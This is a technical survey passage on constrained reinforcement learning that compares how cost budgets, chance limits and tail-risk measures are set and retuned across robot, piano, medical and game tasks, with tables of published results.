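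A chance limit can remove the reason to be careful after a violation. Suppose the first step costs 30 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and the designer allows 10% of episodes to exceed 25. The agent can then take the risky action every time. This raises the total from 30 to 55 in episodes where the first step was costly, but those episodes were already over budget, so the share of episodes that exceed 25 stays at 10%.

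The agent has to remember a single number, the remaining budget. This starts at b_0 = d, and each step subtracts its cost, so b_(t+1) = b_t − c_t. If costs are never negative, then C ≤ d exactly when c_t ≤ b_t at every step. Wachi and colleagues use a discounted form of this fact to turn a limit on the total into a limit on each step. With a budget of 2 and step costs of 1, 0, 1 and 1, the thresholds b_t are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the fourth step breaks the limit.

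These thresholds depend on what has happened so far in the episode, so neither a fixed w nor a schedule of thresholds set in advance could replace them. In a two-step episode with a budget of 1, for example, the agent may incur a cost of 1 on either step but not on both. Any fixed schedule that allows a cost of 1 on either step also allows it on both. In the survey's matching result for the mean, E[c_t] ≤ E[b_t], the threshold is not fixed either, because the expected remaining budget depends on the policy.

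Keeping track of the budget makes planning harder. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Each step offers one item, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. With two separate budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard.

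The difficulty of planning depends on how many different running totals of cost can occur. With an indicator cost and a budget of 25, the possible totals are the 26 whole numbers from 0 to 25, so the planner needs at most 26 copies of each state. Costs with many decimal places can produce a different total for almost every history. In McMahan and Zhu's tests with random costs, an exact solution took about a minute for a 15-step episode. A version that rounded the costs solved 100-step episodes in about 2 seconds, but its policies could exceed the budget by up to 10%.

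Small changes to a hard budget can also have large effects. If the only action with a reward costs 25, reducing the budget from 25 to 24.9 cuts the best possible return to zero. Under a mean budget of 24.9, the agent could still take that action 99.6% of the time.

### How large the tail is in practice

Evaluations on Safety-Gymnasium commonly report mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming also measured CVaR_0.1, and called a policy tail-safe if this was at most 25, the budget that the benchmark's users normally apply to the mean. They first tested five algorithms that constrain mean cost, on three tasks in which a simple robot drives to goals or presses buttons among hazards. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout of objects, and without random variation in the robot's actions. They report results for all five algorithms on PointGoal1 but for only two on each of the other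 tasks.

The table gives their averages over the available training runs. The last column, the average cost of the other 90% of episodes, can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% | Other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
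| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The highest figure comes from a single run, but a later comparison supports it. In that comparison, three runs of the same algorithm on the same task averaged 475, or 19 times the budget.

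In eight of the nine rows, the mean is over 25, so checking it would have been enough to reject those policies without looking at the tail. In seven of those eight, even the 90% of episodes outside the tail average more than 25.

CPO on PointGoal1 is the exception, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst tenth of 139, but its return was about a ninth of the best. On PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal, Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, similarly had a mean cost of 20 and a worst tenth of 204, with a return of about zero. The average cost of the worst tenth can't exceed ten times the overall mean, so practically all of the cost came from those episodes, and the mean must have been slightly above 20 before rounding.

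A more worrying case would be a robot that does its job well and meets the budget on average, but exceeds it in its worst episodes. One run by Tetteh and Fleming comes close. They trained OQ-SAC on versions of PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, using one training seed for each. With a single hazard, the return was 27.9 and 90 of 100 episodes were within budget, but the worst ten had an average cost of 40.9. They don't give the mean cost over all episodes, but these figures put it at 26.6 at most, and it was probably well below the budget of 25.

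The other runs show how a chance limit and a tail limit can disagree on real policies:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, only 6% of episodes went over budget. That would satisfy a 10% limit on the chance of going over budget, but those six episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177. The policy for sixteen hazards kept more episodes within budget than the policy for eight, but the cost of its worst 10% of episodes was more than twice as high.

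### Tightening the limit

A natural response to a large tail is to train with a stricter limit or to limit the tail directly. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of method on PointGoal1 and repeated two of them on PointButton1:

- The agent maximises return only in states from which it predicts that it can stay safe, and minimises the risk of a violation elsewhere.
- The agent observes its remaining budget and receives a penalty instead of the task reward once it has overspent.
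- The multiplier λ responds to the tail of the ten most recent training episodes instead of their mean.
- The critic predicts a range of possible future costs for each action, and the agent pays a penalty based on the highest ones.

None of the 16 constrained policies given the standard test on PointGoal1 was tail-safe. As the penalties became stronger, return fell towards zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, this cost stayed between 200 and 420 at every level of tightening.

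The trained robots did no useful work and still had very unsafe episodes, so they weren't simply giving up return for safety. A robot that parked outside the hazards would also have a return of about zero, but it would have no violations. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards lie in places the robot has to pass through, which makes it hard for a penalty to discourage only the dangerous actions. Their tests don't isolate the cause, and each setting had only one training run.

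Tightening worked better for simulated robots that run under a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian with the normal target of 25 had a mean cost of 308 overall and 597 in the worst tenth, averaged over three runs. A single run with a target of 10 had zero cost in the worst tenth and a return of 1,693. On Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each produced a tail-safe policy with a target of 5. The targets of 10 and 5 are looser than the 2.5 that would guarantee a safe tail for any distribution of costs. PPO-Lagrangian was not tail-safe on HalfCheetah at any of the three targets tried.

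OQ-SAC, which penalises the predicted tail cost, was tail-safe in every run on three of the four speed-limit tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, it was tail-safe in four of five runs and narrowly missed in the other, at 28.3. It was not tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks.

OQ-SAC remained tail-safe in all its runs on HalfCheetah and Hopper even when Tetteh and Fleming penalized mean cost instead of tail cost, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain its success. They also chose a fixed penalty weight for each task, from 20 to 30 for the speed-limit tasks and from 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation. Because these weights were fixed, the budget of 25 played no direct part in training. Tetteh and Fleming used it to judge the finished policies.

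Tetteh and Fleming connect the difference to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. OQ-SAC kept all 200 of its test episodes on HalfCheetah within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, at most 7% of episodes were both safe and successful. A runner can probably obey a speed limit in much the same way every time, whereas a robot among hazards faces a new layout in each episode. But on each speed-limit task at least one method controlled the tail, while no method did on any navigation task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the cost pattern from the other differences between the two groups.

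Limiting the tail also requires a good estimate of it. WCSAC, another algorithm in the comparison, assumes that future cost follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for which

CVaR_0.1 ≈ μ + 1.755σ

Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing in the rest. Then μ is 10 and σ is 30, and the formula gives about 63 for the mean cost of the worst tenth, when the true value is 100. WCSAC was tail-safe in every run on two of the four speed-limit tasks, but on Hopper the cost of its worst tenth of episodes averaged 180. Its critic also predicts discounted cost, so WCSAC penalises the CVaR of discounted cost rather than of total episode cost.

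### When safe cases offset unsafe ones

A limit on the mean lets some episodes exceed it if others stay below it. In the opening example, episodes that started in the right state stayed below the limit, which let the agent make the unsafe move in some episodes that started in the left state. Whether this is acceptable depends on who bears the harm. It may be reasonable to average wear over two deliveries by the same robot, but a patient injured in one treatment does not benefit when the next patient's treatment goes well.

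Measures of violation differ in whether they permit such offsetting. For n episodes with costs C_1 to C_n, compare

average excess: (1/n) Σ (C_i − d)

average overspend: (1/n) Σ max(0, C_i − d)

If episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 50, and the budget is 25, the average excess (cost minus budget) is 0, but the average overspend is 12.5. The overspend is the rectified excess, meaning that negative values are replaced with zero, so episodes under budget don't offset episodes over budget. The average overspend is zero only if every episode stays within budget.

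A small average overspend also limits the cost of the worst episodes. If the average overspend is e, then CVaR_α is at most d + e/α, because even if all the overspending falls in the worst fraction α of episodes, their average cost exceeds the budget d by at most e/α. With a budget of 25 and an average overspend of 1, the worst tenth of episodes cost at most 35 on average.

The same choice arises when researchers score a whole training run. Suppose the budget is 25 violations per episode, and the agent averages 45 in the first half of training and 5 in the second. The average excess over the run is zero, although the agent was far over budget for half of it. The accumulated excess that Singh and colleagues track can cancel out in the same way. If researchers instead rectify each policy's excess, counting negative values as zero, before averaging, the result is 10 per episode. Later policies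 then can't make up for earlier ones, but a policy's safe episodes can still offset its own unsafe ones. To prevent that too, researchers have to rectify each episode separately.

When cases can offset each other, the meaning of the budget also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a robot has a mean budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode and starts in a layout without hazards half the time. It can average 50 unsafe steps in the other half. If the designer removes the empty layouts from training, the robot can average only 25 across the remaining layouts under the same budget.

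Wachi and colleagues describe language model training as an emerging use of constrained methods, with harmlessness as the constraint and helpfulness as the objective. An episode is then a response to one prompt, and the mean is taken over prompts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts invite harmful responses, and the designer limits harmful responses to 2% on average. The model may then give 20 harmful responses, or one for every five risky prompts. If the designer adds 1,000 harmless prompts, the same 2% limit allows 40 harmful responses, or two for every five risky prompts.

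Offsetting is even easier if a learned cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Nine responses that score −1 and one that scores +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. The language model can also lower its average by making harmless answers more cautious, without changing the harmful one.

Rectified Policy Optimization, a 2024 training method for language models, addresses this problem, which its developers call "safety compensation". It replaces the limit on the average with a limit for every prompt, and penalises only the cost above that limit. In the example, the other nine responses wouldn't reduce the penalty for the one that scores +8, and adding harmless prompts wouldn't loosen the requirement for the risky ones. With a strict limit on every prompt, though, a single prompt that the model can't answer within the limit makes the whole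 problem infeasible.

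## Evidence on whether one budget works across tasks

A designer may have to retune a budget because its units or the task have changed. If a robot's control frequency doubles, for example, doubling its budget of unsafe steps restores the old limit on unsafe time. If the robot instead moves to an arena with twice as many hazards, the units stay the same and a budget of 25 still allows 25 unsafe steps, but the robot may need more skill to stay within it or may have to give up more reward.

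Let V(d) be the highest expected return among policies with an expected cost of at most d. Multiplying every cost by a constant only rescales the cost axis of this curve, whereas changing the task produces a different curve.

Two properties of V help with interpreting experiments. Raising the budget can't lower V, because every policy that was feasible remains feasible. V also never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Suppose one policy has a cost of 40 and a return of 8, and another has a cost and return of zero. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them has an average cost of 20 and an average return of 4, so V(20) is at least 4. If an agent trained with a budget of 20 has an average return below 4, training has not reached the best return possible within that budget.

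### How researchers choose budgets

Ray and colleagues used a budget of 25 for every constrained Safety Gym task, whatever its difficulty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) raise the budget with difficulty. On Safety-Gymnasium, they allow a cost of 5 on three speed-limit tasks, 20 on Goal, 35 on Push and 40 on Button. Over 1,000 steps, these budgets correspond to cost rates from 0.5% to 4%. RAFALE, from a different group, has a budget of 10 on its speed-limit tasks.

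Li and colleagues argue that a uniform budget makes a poor benchmark, because a loose limit has no effect on simple tasks and a tight one makes complex tasks infeasible. Adjusting the budget to the task's difficulty is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but the budget then no longer measures how much harm is acceptable. If a collision does the same damage in every task, a robot is allowed to do twice as much damage on Button as on Goal only because Button is harder.

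Budgets can also scale with episode length. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets them this way in a benchmark where simulated robot hands play piano pieces, with one control step every 0.05 seconds. The cost can record whether a violation occurred, the proportion of monitored joints out of range, or how far the hands exceeded a limit. The budget is 0.05 per step of the piece for the first two costs and 0.02 per step for the third. The table gives the budgets for four of the tasks.

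| Piece | Hands | Cost | Steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Für Elise* | 2 | Proportion of joints out of range | 399 | 19.95 |
| *Clair de Lune* | 2 | Excess joint movement | 588 | 11.76 |
| *Polonaise Op. 40 No. 1* | 3 | Excess power | 563 | 11.26 |
| *The Great Gate of Kiev* | 4 | Excess power | 720 | 14.40 |

This rule keeps the allowed cost per step constant when only the episode length changes. It doesn't make the limits equally demanding, and it can't make a unit of excess power equivalent to a unit of excess joint movement.

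### One budget on six tasks

Li and colleagues tested a uniform budget directly. Their paper is mainly about learning a cost function from comparisons between episodes, but as a reference they also trained PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost, both with the task-specific budgets and with a budget of 20 on all six tasks.

| Task | Task-specific budget | Return | Cost | Return with budget of 20 | Cost with budget of 20 |
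|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 4.82 | 2,803 | 20.78 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 4.88 | 3,075 | 19.54 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 5.03 | 6,248 | 19.68 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 20.70 | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 36.17 | 1.81 | 19.82 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 38.25 | 2.62 | 18.50 |

With the uniform budget, the robot's return was 23.50 on Goal, 1.81 on Push and 2.62 on Button. Each task has its own reward scale, so the evidence that this budget was tighter on Push and Button comes from comparing the two budgets on the same task. Reducing the budget by 43% on Push reduced the return by 62%, and halving it on Button reduced the return by 71%. On the speed-limit tasks, quadrupling the budget raised the return by only 7.0%, 0.6% and 6.3%.

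The results with task-specific budgets are averages over five training seeds. Their standard deviations are 0.67 on Push and 1.06 on Button, so the drops of 2.96 and 6.34 are much larger than the usual variation between runs. Walker2d's gain of 18 is well within its standard deviation of 142. Li and colleagues give no spread for the uniform budget, so small differences are hard to judge.

The results only partly support their explanation. The robots' costs ended within about 1 of the budget of 20 on all three speed-limit tasks. They could have settled anywhere below 20 if the budget had no effect, so it probably still restrained the robots, even though the extra violations added little reward. A budget of 20 was also feasible on Push and Button, since PPO-Lagrangian met it on both.

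The return gained per extra violation shows the same contrast. Between the two budgets, return rose by about 11.5 points per additional unsafe step on HalfCheetah and 0.18 on Push, which is 0.4% and 3.8% of the respective returns with the task-specific budget. A designer could therefore tighten the HalfCheetah budget with little loss of return, while the same change on Push would lose a much larger share.

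Some of the loss on Push must come from training, because a better policy was available. A parked robot makes no progress and hits nothing, so its return and cost are both zero. If the robot followed the policy trained with a budget of 35 in a random 55% of episodes and stayed parked in the rest, its average cost would be 20 and its average return about 2.6, compared with the 1.81 that PPO-Lagrangian achieved. This mixture meets the same mean budget, though it would be a poor choice if the worst episodes matter, because more than half of the episodes would still average 36 violations. The equivalent mixture on Button would achieve a return of about 4.7 instead of 2.62, but that figure is less certain because Button has moving obstacles that might hit a parked robot.

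In the uniform-budget experiment, PPO-Lagrangian needed different budgets to do well on different tasks. A better algorithm or longer training might recover some of the lost return without loosening the limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much loss is unavoidable with a budget of 20.

Dividing the measured cost by the budget puts all tasks on one scale, where 1 means that the cost equals the budget. On Button, this normalised cost is 0.96 with a budget of 40 and 0.93 with a budget of 20. The two policies look almost equally compliant, although one achieves less than a third of the other's return. Normalised cost shows whether agents meet their budgets, but it has to be reported with the return.

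### Budgets learned from labels

Li and colleagues mainly study agents that never see the true cost. Instead, a model learns to infer the cost from two kinds of label, which indicate which of two episodes is preferable and whether an episode is safe. The researchers generated these labels from the true cost and budget, labelling an episode safe if its cost was within the budget. The budget was therefore built into the training data, and the agent only had to keep the learned cost at or below zero.

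With the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model for such comparisons, the robot exceeded the intended budget by 35% on Goal, 20% on Push and 27% on Button. A designer who lowered the budget to offset the overshoot on one task would therefore get the wrong correction on the other two. The overshoot also depended on the budget itself, rising on Push from 20% to 41% when the intended budget fell from 35 to 20.

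Li and colleagues attribute the overshoot to rare, very costly episodes, whose cost the model underestimates. Their method pushes the predicted cost of unsafe episodes further above the limit. Its average true cost was within the task-specific budget on all three tasks, at 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5. With the budget of 20, it slightly exceeded the limit on Push, at 20.7. Changing a budget of this kind also requires relabelling some episodes from safe to unsafe.

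### Unconstrained cost as a measure of tightness

One way to judge how demanding a budget is before constrained training is to train an agent that ignores cost. If its average cost is C_0, a budget below C_0 requires a cut of

1 − d/C_0

If C_0 is below the budget, the constraint has no effect on that agent. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) give the figures for four Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. They trained SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm, without a constraint, and also recorded people completing the tasks by keyboard without violations. The table also shows how much cost would have to fall to meet a budget of 25.

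| Task | SAC's cost | Cut needed for 25 | SAC's return | Human return at zero cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 49 | 49% | 27.5 | 11.4 |
| PointCircle2 | 392 | 94% | 58.8 | 24.3 |
| CarButton1 | 299 | 92% | 19.5 | 14.1 |
| CarPush2 | 245 | 90% | 1.5 | 7.5 |

To meet the same budget, SAC must remove about half of its violations on PointGoal1 and nearly all of them on PointCircle2. The required reduction can vary almost as much between difficulty levels of a single task. On the Goal task, Ji and colleagues' unconstrained PPO agent would have to cut its cost by 48% at level 1 and 84% at level 2 to meet a budget of 25, although part of that increase may come from counting overlapping violations twice.

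C_0 depends on the algorithm as well as the task. Papadopoulos and Vouros also trained PPO with two sets of hyperparameters. On CarButton1, its cost was 460 with one and 432 with the other, compared with 299 for SAC. On PointCircle2, one set gave an average cost of 250 with a standard deviation of 218 across three seeds, so a single run could have made the same budget look tight or loose. A designer who uses this measure needs several runs of the algorithm that will later be constrained.

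A large cut doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of return. On CarPush2, the human demonstrators earned about five times as much as SAC with no violations. SAC's 245 violations were mostly a sign that it hadn't learned to push the object well. On PointCircle2, the human return was only 41% of SAC's, which suggests that leaving the permitted area helps a robot earn more on that task. The human returns are only a lower bound on what a safe policy can earn, since a person at a keyboard doesn't control the robot optimally.

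The demonstrations also help explain the results on Push and Button. Low returns under a tight budget could mean that the task can't be done safely, or that the algorithm hasn't learned to do it safely. CarPush2 and CarButton1 use a different robot from Li and colleagues' tasks, but people completed both without violations, so pushing an object or pressing buttons doesn't inherently require unsafe steps.

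The size of the cut also doesn't predict how easily an algorithm can achieve it. Papadopoulos and Vouros compared four methods that learn from 40 human demonstrations without seeing the cost. On PointCircle2, one of them, VICRL, reduced the cost by almost 99%, to 5.5, and slightly exceeded the human return. On PointGoal1, no method got the cost below 34, and the one that came closest earned less than half the human return. None of the methods was aiming for a budget of 25, so these results don't measure how well they would meet one. They do show that the 94% cut needed to reach 25 on PointCircle2 can be easier to learn than the 49% cut needed on PointGoal1. This may be because PointCircle2's only constraint is a boundary around the permitted area, while PointGoal1 has hazards scattered across the arena.

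Unconstrained cost is therefore a good check on whether a budget will affect an agent at all. Finding out how much the budget reduces performance requires training at several budgets on the same task.

### Changing only the budget

Xu and colleagues tested budgets of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 on the power-limited piano task with four hands. They trained two constrained algorithms, CPO and CUP, at each budget, using three seeds and 5 million steps per run. For a piece of 720 steps, these budgets allow an average excess of 0.006, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.2 per step. The piece, the hands and the definition of cost stayed the same.

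The F1 score measured musical accuracy by combining the proportion of pressed keys that were correct with the proportion of required keys that were pressed. With CPO, the two tighter budgets gave lower rewards and F1 scores than the two looser ones. With CUP, loosening the budget didn't consistently help, and the loosest budget produced the lowest average F1 score at the end of training. Neither algorithm brought its average cost down to the tightest budget of 4.32.

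The result for CUP is consistent with the rule that V can't fall as the budget grows, because that rule applies to the best policy, which a training run may not find. The larger budget may have led CUP towards worse policies, or the difference may be due to chance, since an average over three seeds is imprecise. The algorithms also maximise reward rather than the F1 score. The reward includes moving fingertips close to the right keys, so a policy could earn more reward while playing less accurately.

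Loosening a budget therefore doesn't reliably fix poor performance. If CUP performs badly with a budget of 144, the designer should check the training before allowing more violations. Failing to meet a budget of 4.32 also doesn't prove that the limit is infeasible, because longer training or another algorithm might meet it.

A sweep also takes a lot of compute. Testing four budgets with two algorithms and three seeds takes 24 runs and 120 million training steps for a single task. Training one policy for many budgets, as the next section describes, can reduce the compute needed.

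### Same number, different constraint

In two OmniPiano tasks, four hands play *The Great Gate of Kiev* with the same episode length and a budget of 14.4, but one task limits excess joint movement and the other limits excess power. Across their joint-range tasks, Xu and colleagues found that CPO and another algorithm, OnCRPO, reduced cost without losing reward or accuracy compared with unconstrained PPO. Under power limits, the algorithms also reduced cost but earned less reward and played less accurately.

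A likely reason is that a hand can often reach the same key with its joints in a different position, whereas pressing keys quickly takes power. Whatever the cause, limiting the two costs affected performance differently, even with the same budget and episode length. Both costs measure an excess relative to a limit, but the limits concern different physical quantities, so there is no reason to expect a budget of 14.4 to be equally strict for both.

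Changing the number of hands alters both the units and the task. Xu and colleagues compared two, three and four hands on the same piece, with a budget of 14.4 each time. They also kept the total power allowance the same, so each hand had half as much power with four hands as with two. The four-hand policies earned less reward and were worse at keeping cost down.

Arithmetic could correct part of this. When the number of hands doubles, the power allowance should double if the aim is to protect each hand's motors, but stay the same if the aim is to protect a shared power supply. Even with the right allowance, four hands are harder to coordinate and can get in each other's way. Xu and colleagues therefore caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more movements to control.

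### A medical limit under different algorithms and schedules

A limit can also become harder or easier to meet while the task stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested treatment policies on a simulated sepsis patient built from one intensive-care record. The policies controlled the patient's oxygen, intravenous fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. Treatment counted as safe if blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, stayed at or below 8.5 millimoles per litre. This limit applies to the patient's condition at each moment instead of a sum of costs, but it raises the same question of whether one number is equally strict in different settings.

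The study compared four algorithms: CPO and PCPO, which trained with a safety constraint, and SAC and TRPO, which did not. Each was run with two schedules that allowed at most eight decisions. One schedule spaced the decisions evenly, while the adaptive schedule let the policy also choose how long to wait before the next decision. The table gives the share of simulated treatments that were safe.

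| Algorithm | Adaptive schedule | Evenly spaced decisions |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 100% | 0.6% |
| PCPO | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| SAC | 25.8% | 0% |
| TRPO | 3.2% | 0.2% |

With CPO, the same limit was easy to meet on an adaptive schedule but almost impossible to meet with evenly spaced decisions. Neither a constrained algorithm nor an adaptive schedule was enough by itself, so it makes sense to choose the limit together with the algorithm and the timing of decisions. A clinician who loosened the limit because CPO failed with evenly spaced decisions would accept more risk when a better schedule could fix the problem.

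CPO and PCPO also met the limit in different ways, although their safety rates were nearly the same. With the adaptive schedule, CPO increased treatment in 88% of cases where the patient's oxygen saturation or urine output was too low, but PCPO did so in only 16%.

Wang and colleagues trained each policy once and tested it on 500 simulated treatments, so the results don't show how much performance might vary between training runs. The random disturbances were 20 times as large in the tests as in training. A policy that stayed just below the limit of 8.5 in training could therefore exceed the same limit in testing.

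### Why these experiments can't replace a test of T or γ

None of these comparisons changes the episode length T or the discount factor γ while keeping the episodic budget and the rest of the task fixed. The piano pieces differ in notes as well as length, and their budgets grow with length. The uniform-budget experiment changes d, and the medical comparison changes when the policy acts. These comparisons show that different tasks and training methods may need different budgets, but they don't measure how much of the retuning after a change in T or γ is due to the budget's units changing.

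Halving the budget d reduces the allowed cost per step by the same amount as doubling the episode length. But doubling the length also gives the agent more time to earn reward, makes its starting position less important, and halves the number of episodes it completes in the same number of training steps. If the agent updates its multiplier after a fixed number of episodes, it also makes half as many updates. A sweep over d at a fixed episode length does not measure these effects.

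The same problem arises with γ. Raising γ lengthens the critic's effective horizon, which changes how the agent learns. Changing the budget doesn't affect that horizon, so converting the budget with κ corrects the units but not the change in learning.

A direct test could use Safety Gym's Goal task, where a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one, so episodes can be any length. A researcher could train the same algorithm with episodes of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, first with a fixed budget of d = 25 and then with budgets scaled to episode length, at 12.5, 25 and 50. The fixed budget would allow cost rates of 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, while the scaled budgets would keep the rate at 2.5%. If the return per step varied in the first set of runs but hardly at all in the second, most of the effect of episode length would come from setting the budget per episode rather than per step.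 Any variation in the second set would come from the task, the training or chance.

To test discounting, the researcher could keep 1,000-step episodes and an episodic budget of 25, and train with γ_c at 0.99 and 0.999. If the critic stops counting cost at the time limit, one set of runs would use a discounted limit of 2.5 for both discount factors, and the other would raise it to 15.8 at 0.999. Measuring the undiscounted cost of complete episodes would show whether the higher limit restored the intended budget of 25. Keeping the reward's discount factor fixed would ensure that the agent's valuation of future reward didn't change between runs and affect the result.

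## Ways to set budgets that need less retuning

A designer can do part of the retuning between two tasks with arithmetic, before training. Suppose a budget works well on task A and the designer wants the same limit on task B.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length T | 1,000 | 400 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Cost of an unsafe step | 1 | 1.2 on average, summed over channels |
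| Episodic budget d | 25 | ? |
| Discounted budget h | 2.5 | ? |

If "the same limit" means the same share of unsafe steps, which is 2.5% on task A, the conversion for task B goes as follows:

unsafe steps: 0.025 × 400 = 10

episodic budget: d = 10 × 1.2 = 12

conversion factor: κ = (1 − 0.995^400) / (0.005 × 400) ≈ 0.433

discounted budget: h = κd ≈ 5.19

Skipping the conversion can make the limit too loose or too strict. An algorithm that limits the undiscounted total with the old d = 25 allows about 21 unsafe steps (25/1.2), twice as many as intended. An algorithm that limits discounted cost with the old h = 2.5 allows about 5 (2.5/(0.433 × 1.2)), half as many as intended.

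The result depends on choosing to preserve the rate of unsafe steps. Preserving the total of 25 instead would require d = 30 and h ≈ 13. The result also assumes that violations are evenly spread over the episode and that the channel ratio stays at 1.2. If all 10 unsafe steps came at the start of the episode, their discounted cost would be about 11.7, more than twice the limit. If they all came at the end, it would be about 1.7. If the agent learns to avoid overlapping violations, the channel ratio falls to 1 and d = 12 allows 12 unsafe steps. The designer should therefore treat 5.19 as a starting value, count the trained policy's unsafe steps and compare the count with 10.

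### Budgets stated as a share of time

If both tasks used an indicator cost and a limit of "2.5% of steps", the designer would not have to convert the limit between them. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) propose stating all limits this way in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They had video games in mind, where a designer may want a computer-controlled character to look at a marker 90% of the time or stay out of lava 99% of the time.

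Each of their costs is an indicator of one behaviour. To remove the discount factor and the episode length from the limit, they divide the discounted cost by the sum of the discount weights:

Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = κT

On task A, Z is almost exactly 100, so dividing the budget of 2.5 by Z gives 0.025. On task B with an indicator cost, the discounted budget would be 4.33 and Z is 173, which also gives 0.025.

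The normalised sum still gives early steps more weight, so it equals the share of time spent in violation only if violations are evenly spread. In their experiments, Roy and colleagues avoid this by averaging the cost over a batch of recent steps, all with equal weight, and adjusting the multiplier based on that average. The learned critics still discount future cost, but the algorithm never compares their predictions with a limit, so it needs no discounted budget.

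Researchers first tried to produce the wanted behaviour with fixed penalties in Arena, a small navigation environment, testing seven weights for each requirement. With two requirements, only 2 of the 49 trained agents met both and also did well at reaching the goal. With three requirements, none of the 343 agents met all three and did well at reaching the goal.

Roy and colleagues then trained agents with a Lagrangian method and limits stated as shares of time. Such limits are easy to understand, but an agent can struggle to meet several of them and still learn its task. Agents with a single limit met it and learned the task, while an agent with five limits met them all but failed to reach its goal. It succeeded when a sixth requirement was added, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and it learned faster when that requirement's multiplier could also raise the weight on the main reward.

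They also trained an agent in OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, mountains and tunnels. The table shows what they kept and what they changed.

| Setting | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker, at most | 10% | 10% |
| Off the ground, at most | 40% | 40% |
| Energy below the minimum, at most | 1% | 1% |
| In lava, at most | 1% | 0.1% |
| Above the speed limit, at most | 1% | no limit |
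| Goal reached, at least | 99% | 80% |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Step size for multipliers | 0.03 | 0.00005 |

Three limits kept their values although the effective horizon grew from 10 steps to 100, while the lava limit became ten times stricter. In long episodes, the discounted budget for a 10% share would have had to rise from 1 to 10. The agent learned the task and respected its limits in OpenWorld too, after up to 50 million steps of training. Stating limits as shares saved work on the budget, but the learning algorithm still needed different settings, including a multiplier step size 600 times smaller. These results are encouraging, but they come from one pair of environments, and nobody trained a comparison agent with unconverted discounted budgets.

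The torque limit that Tessler and colleagues set, the same 25% for six very different robots, is a relative measure too.

A share of time is a cost rate, so an agent can lower it by waiting somewhere safe. Very small shares are also hard to measure. Roy and colleagues updated the multipliers in OpenWorld from batches of 5,000 steps. If the agent spends 0.1% of its time in lava, a batch contains about 5 lava steps, and the count could easily be 2 or 8 by chance.

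### Budgets relative to a baseline

A designer can also set the budget as a fraction of the cost that some baseline policy incurs:

d = ρC_0

where C_0 is the baseline's average cost and ρ might be 0.5. Roy and colleagues describe a related practice in earlier work by Zhang, Vuong and Ross, who ran PPO without a constraint to find the typical range of costs and then chose their limits.

A budget proportional to the baseline's cost, C_0, stays equally strict under any change that multiplies every policy's cost by the same factor, because C_0 and the costs of new policies change together. If the step cost rises from 1 to 10, the budget becomes ten times as large. If a longer episode gives the baseline four times as many violations, the budget becomes four times as large. The designer has to measure C_0 again after each change, but doesn't have to know which conversion formula applies.

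The objection to budgets that rise with a task's difficulty also applies here, because the budget depends on what is easy instead of what is acceptable. With ρ = 0.5 and Papadopoulos and Vouros's unconstrained SAC agents as the baseline, the budget would be 24.5 on PointGoal1 and 196 on PointCircle2.

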